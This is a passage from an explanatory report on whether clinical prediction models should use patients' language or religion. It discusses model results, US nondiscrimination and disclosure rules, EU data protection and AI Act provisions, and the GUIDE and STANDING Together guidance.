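| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Choice alone made almost no difference to overall error. The middle column shows results when patients can pick between one marker-aware and one marker-blind model, and its figures are within 0.2 points of those in the first column. The large gains came from the bigger pool of models, which a hospital could use without offering any choice. Choice mattered more for individual groups. Requiring everyone to report harmed at least one group in five of the six datasets, but the two-model system harmed none. The full system harmed one group in the MIMIC data.

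The eICU result is surprisingly good. That dataset has 1,341 patients in eight groups, so a model for a single group would have been trained on about 130 patients, with 49 inputs. Other researchers should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

In the earlier readmission example, Spanish speakers would get better predictions by reporting their language, and Cantonese speakers by withholding it. The system could detect this only with enough patients in each group, so it could not reliably advise the 100 patients who spoke other languages. It also assumes that patients want an accurate score rather than a high or low one.

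Hospitals usually already know a patient's language, so declining would have to mean that the model can't use the field but the ward still can. Staff would need to ask about each use separately, or a patient who doesn't want the model to use her language might lose her interpreter. The hospital would also need permission to use the field to check the model. Patients who decline may differ from those who don't, and without the field the hospital couldn't tell whether the model predicted poorly for them.

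## What law and professional guidance say

The law limits which of these options a hospital can choose, and it treats language and religion differently. The main American rule on clinical tools covers language under national origin but does not cover religion. European data protection law lists religious belief as sensitive information but does not mention language.

| Law | Language | Religion | Status in early December 2026 |
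|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule | Covered through national origin | Not listed | In force |
| US health IT disclosure rule | Named | Not named | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 9 | Not named, but can reveal ethnic origin | Named | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10(5) | Only where it counts as sensitive data | Covered | Original start dates in August 2026 and August 2027, with a delay proposed in November 2025 |

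### Section 1557 and national origin

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, notes that this includes any provider that takes Medicare payments. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which can be anything from a paper flowchart to an AI model. The provision, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

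- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools have inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to health care organizations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The wider Section 1557 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), was still in the eCFR, the online federal code, on July 16, 2026, and federal officials were still relying on it in October.

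The rule covers a language field because the definition of national origin includes a person's "linguistic characteristics". The notice that hospitals must give patients explicitly lists limited English proficiency and primary language under national origin. A preferred-language column in a readmission model would therefore probably count as an input that measures national origin, although none of the worked examples in the HHS letter concerns language.

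Religion isn't one of the six characteristics, so a hospital doesn't have to review a model just because it uses a religion column. One clause of the rule does mention religious freedom, but it excuses hospitals from requirements that would violate federal protections for religion and conscience. One could argue that some religion codes are cultural characteristics of a national origin group, more plausibly for "Hindu" than for "Baptist" or "Jehovah's Witness", but the argument would be ambitious. State law can cover religion where the rule doesn't. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, forbids businesses to discriminate by religion or primary language.

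The federal rule also gives hospitals a reason to record a patient's language, and that reason doesn't apply to religion. When a patient with limited English needs an interpreter, the hospital must offer a qualified one free of charge, and it can't normally rely on a relative. The Tamil-speaking patient's daughter could interpret in an emergency while the ward looked for someone qualified, or if the patient asked for her in private with a qualified interpreter present. A hospital that stopped recording language to keep it out of its models would struggle to meet these duties.

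### What a hospital has to do about a marker

The rule doesn't ban any input. The HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote that it would judge a hospital's efforts case by case and expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the vendor had told the hospital about the inputs and whether the hospital had customized the tool. It suggested asking vendors for a list of inputs and, if they won't provide one, testing whether the output changes with the marker, much like a swap test. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting staff override the tool, auditing its results or telling patients about it.

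For example, a hospital may keep using the older kidney equation that adjusts for race, but it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients don't lose referrals or places on a transplant list because of the adjustment. The office added that race is "more suspect" as an input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. It didn't say how language compares with either.

The duties to identify and fix risky tools depend on what the inputs measure, so they may not cover models that use proxies. The cost-prediction algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so a hospital could have argued that it had no duty to identify the algorithm. DLA Piper objects that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm blames for much of the bias in health care AI. A hospital could also escape these duties by removing language from a model's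 inputs, even if this made predictions worse for patients who prefer another language.

The letter casts some doubt on this reading because its examples of tools that may need corrective steps include the pulse oximeter, which has no input for race. If the office was right to include it, proxies may count too.

The general prohibition applies to marker-blind models too, but it has become less clear what a patient would have to prove. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's Title VI regulations used to prohibit practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for discriminatory effects, known as disparate-impact liability, from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS (2026) announced the same change on July 23, 2026.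 LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS issued its rule without inviting public comment and that the rule took effect immediately.

This could matter a great deal for language, because the harm often comes from practices that look neutral, such as sending every patient the same reminder in English. The first hypothetical readmission model missed returning patients twice as often when they preferred a language other than English. If nobody intended that, the obvious legal claim would have been one based on effects. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, objected to the Justice Department's rule partly because people with limited English would lose this protection.

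The July change narrowed the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations. It did not change the text of the Section 1557 rule, but that rule requires hospitals to follow those prohibitions. The Section 1557 rule's own general ban remains, and courts will have to decide whether it covers unintended effects. Until they do, a cautious hospital lawyer may prefer a model that ignores group markers but has unequal errors to a more accurate one that uses them, because the second openly classifies patients by group.

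### The disclosure rule that ends in December

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required makers of certified health record software to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supply, including its inputs, who paid for it, what it is for, which data it learned from and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of specific demographic data among the required disclosures. The rule itself lists race, ethnicity and language, among others, but not religion.

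The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, has withdrawn the disclosure requirement. It had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 but still ends the disclosures. The rule came out on October 28, and the requirement ends on December 28.

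Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, summarizes the office's reasons: that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects the whole package of changes to save $1.55 billion.

The last of those reasons is weak for group markers. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to find out which tools use national origin, and the disclosures were the easiest way to find out. Many tools built into health records also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review. The Office for Civil Rights considers what information a hospital had, so the hospital's duty could even be easier to satisfy when a vendor discloses nothing.

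Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. A hospital that does this should add religion to the list.

### Religious belief in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, whether or not anyone makes a decision with it. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief, unless an exception applies. It does not list language as a special category. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of health care and, with safeguards, scientific research.

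Article 9 of the GDPR lists religion but not language among its special categories of data, but this difference matters less in a hospital. Health data are also a special category, and the regulation's preamble counts information collected when a person registers for care as health data. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2022 that the special categories include data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic. A language entry of "Tamil" reveals a lot about a patient's likely ethnic origin, while "French" in a Paris hospital reveals almost nothing. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that a language column is ordinary data.

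European discrimination law treats language and religion more equally. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on either, though it mainly binds EU institutions and national governments when they apply EU law.

### Collecting a marker only to check the model

A developer who leaves religion out of a model still needs to know patients' religion to check whether the model makes more errors for some faiths than for others. Privacy laws that restrict the use of this data can therefore make discrimination harder to detect.

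Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act is meant to resolve this conflict. It lets developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be good enough. They must also restrict access to the data, record why they needed the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

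The deletion requirement is awkward because a model's errors can change whenever care changes. A developer who deletes the religion data after one audit will have to collect them again for the next.

Small groups make it harder to show that the data are strictly necessary. Suppose one patient in forty belongs to a particular faith, and a model makes wrong predictions for 25% of those patients and 20% of everyone else. An audit would need about 540 members of the faith to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, so the developer would have to record the religion of about 22,000 people. Recruiting members of the faith directly would require far fewer people, but volunteers may differ from other patients.

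Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the rules for high-risk systems start in August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates. It also proposed extending the Act's permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, so that it would cover other AI systems and the organizations that use them. The original text covers only developers, so a hospital auditing a model it has bought would need one of the GDPR's exceptions instead. Anyone planning an audit should check the current text first.

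The Section 1557 rule is less of an obstacle. A marker that a hospital keeps only for audits isn't a model input, so it doesn't trigger the duties in 92.210, and the Office for Civil Rights recommends auditing. Anywhere, it is sensible to store the marker in a separate file that the model can't read and to give the developer only each group's error rates. Even error rates can expose individuals when a group is very small, such as four people.

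### GUIDE and the two meanings of discrimination

The most detailed professional guidance is about race. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) contains 31 items that a panel of 14 American and European experts developed over five rounds, with two patient focus groups. At least 75% of the panel supported each item.

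The panel began with two principles that both oppose discrimination but can conflict. Anticlassification means treating individuals without regard to their group, which rules out race as an input. Antisubordination means preventing harm to already disadvantaged groups, which may require including race if leaving it out would give them worse care.

Some professional societies and scholars have called for removing race from all clinical models. The panel shared their concern that using race implicitly encourages doctors to think of it as a medical category, but did not recommend removing it in every case. When a prediction informs a patient's own decision, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, the panel thought including race could be justified if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and independent of other information the hospital could obtain. For models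 used in rationing, the panel would allow race only where omitting it would harm people of color.

Developers who include race should explain why, and clinicians or health systems should tell patients that the prediction uses it. The panel didn't set a threshold for how much added accuracy would justify including race. Ladin and colleagues also accept that a race-blind model may often be preferable when better accuracy brings only a modest clinical benefit, a position close to that of people who want race removed.

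Their main example is a model of diabetes risk in more than a million people with prediabetes, among whom Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop the disease. If a lifestyle program took the quarter of patients at highest risk, they write, Black patients would make up 31% of the group under the race-blind model and 51% under the race-aware one. The second figure is hard to believe, because Black patients would have to make up nearly 13% of the whole sample even if the program took every one of them. The percentages more likely describe the share of Black patients who would qualify, and a rise from 31% to 51% would still be a large improvement.

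GUIDE also recommends comparing groups by calibration and AUROC rather than by error rates. In a simulation, Ladin and colleagues applied a model with perfectly correct risk estimates to two groups with average risks of 7.1% and 13.0%. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 42% of the cases in the first group and 78% in the second, so an auditor who looked only at missed cases would reject it.

The panel considered only race, and warned that its conclusions reflect an American context and may not suit other countries. It gave France and the Netherlands as examples of countries with laws against collecting data on race or ethnicity, which makes disparities harder to study and correct.

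The three conditions are still useful for other markers. A preferred-language field may fail the third if the hospital can record interpreter need instead. Most religion codes would fail the first because the groups are too small.

### STANDING Together and appraisal checklists

STANDING Together is an international project on the datasets behind medical AI. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published the project's 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, after 194 people from 25 countries voted on draft items. The recommendations form two sets, one for people who compile datasets and one for people who use them to build or test models.

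These recommendations cover race and other personal attributes. They address implicit as well as explicit use because a model can infer an attribute that is missing from its inputs. A developer who deletes the column for patients' language but trains the model on nurses' notes should therefore report that it may still be using language. Under Section 1557, however, deleting the column might end the hospital's duty to review the model.

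Alderman and colleagues also warn that merging small groups into "other" can hide them, and that records for underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or wrong. The Toronto language data had both problems. Under the project's guidance, developers decide whether to keep a marker, but they should examine and disclose the consequences of their choice. They can remove a marker as long as somebody checks the result.

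Reviewers can use appraisal checklists such as PROBAST to assess the risk of bias in a published prediction study, where "bias" means flawed methods rather than unfairness to a group. The GUIDE panel considered such guidance necessary but not sufficient to prevent a model from working worse for some racial groups. Under the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, developers should report results for key subgroups, but they choose which subgroups are key. They could therefore follow the guideline without reporting any results by language or religion.

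### Does anyone comply?

There is very little evidence on compliance with the Section 1557 rule. HHS didn't prescribe specific steps, so there is no simple action to measure, and nobody seems to have published a count of hospitals that have reviewed their tools.

The evidence on the disclosure rule mostly concerns who read the disclosures. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the rule, and that some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were intended for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not for clinicians. That is a good reply to ONC's complaint that clinicians rarely looked at them, but neither side's argument shows whether the disclosures were accurate or changed what hospitals bought.

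Few papers on fairness in clinical AI state whether the model used attributes such as race or sex, and the highly cited papers that Rountree and colleagues reviewed reported no fairness metrics. Many of these papers probably predate the 2024 guidelines, so they aren't evidence of whether the guidelines work. Removing a marker doesn't guarantee better reporting. Developers have removed race from equations for kidney function, urinary infections in children and vaginal birth after a cesarean, but Ladin and colleagues complain that not all of them showed how well the new versions were calibrated in each racial group.

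A Medicare pilot shows that regulators can find problems when they check AI tools. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in six states. In its first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. None of the reported problems concerned group markers. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.
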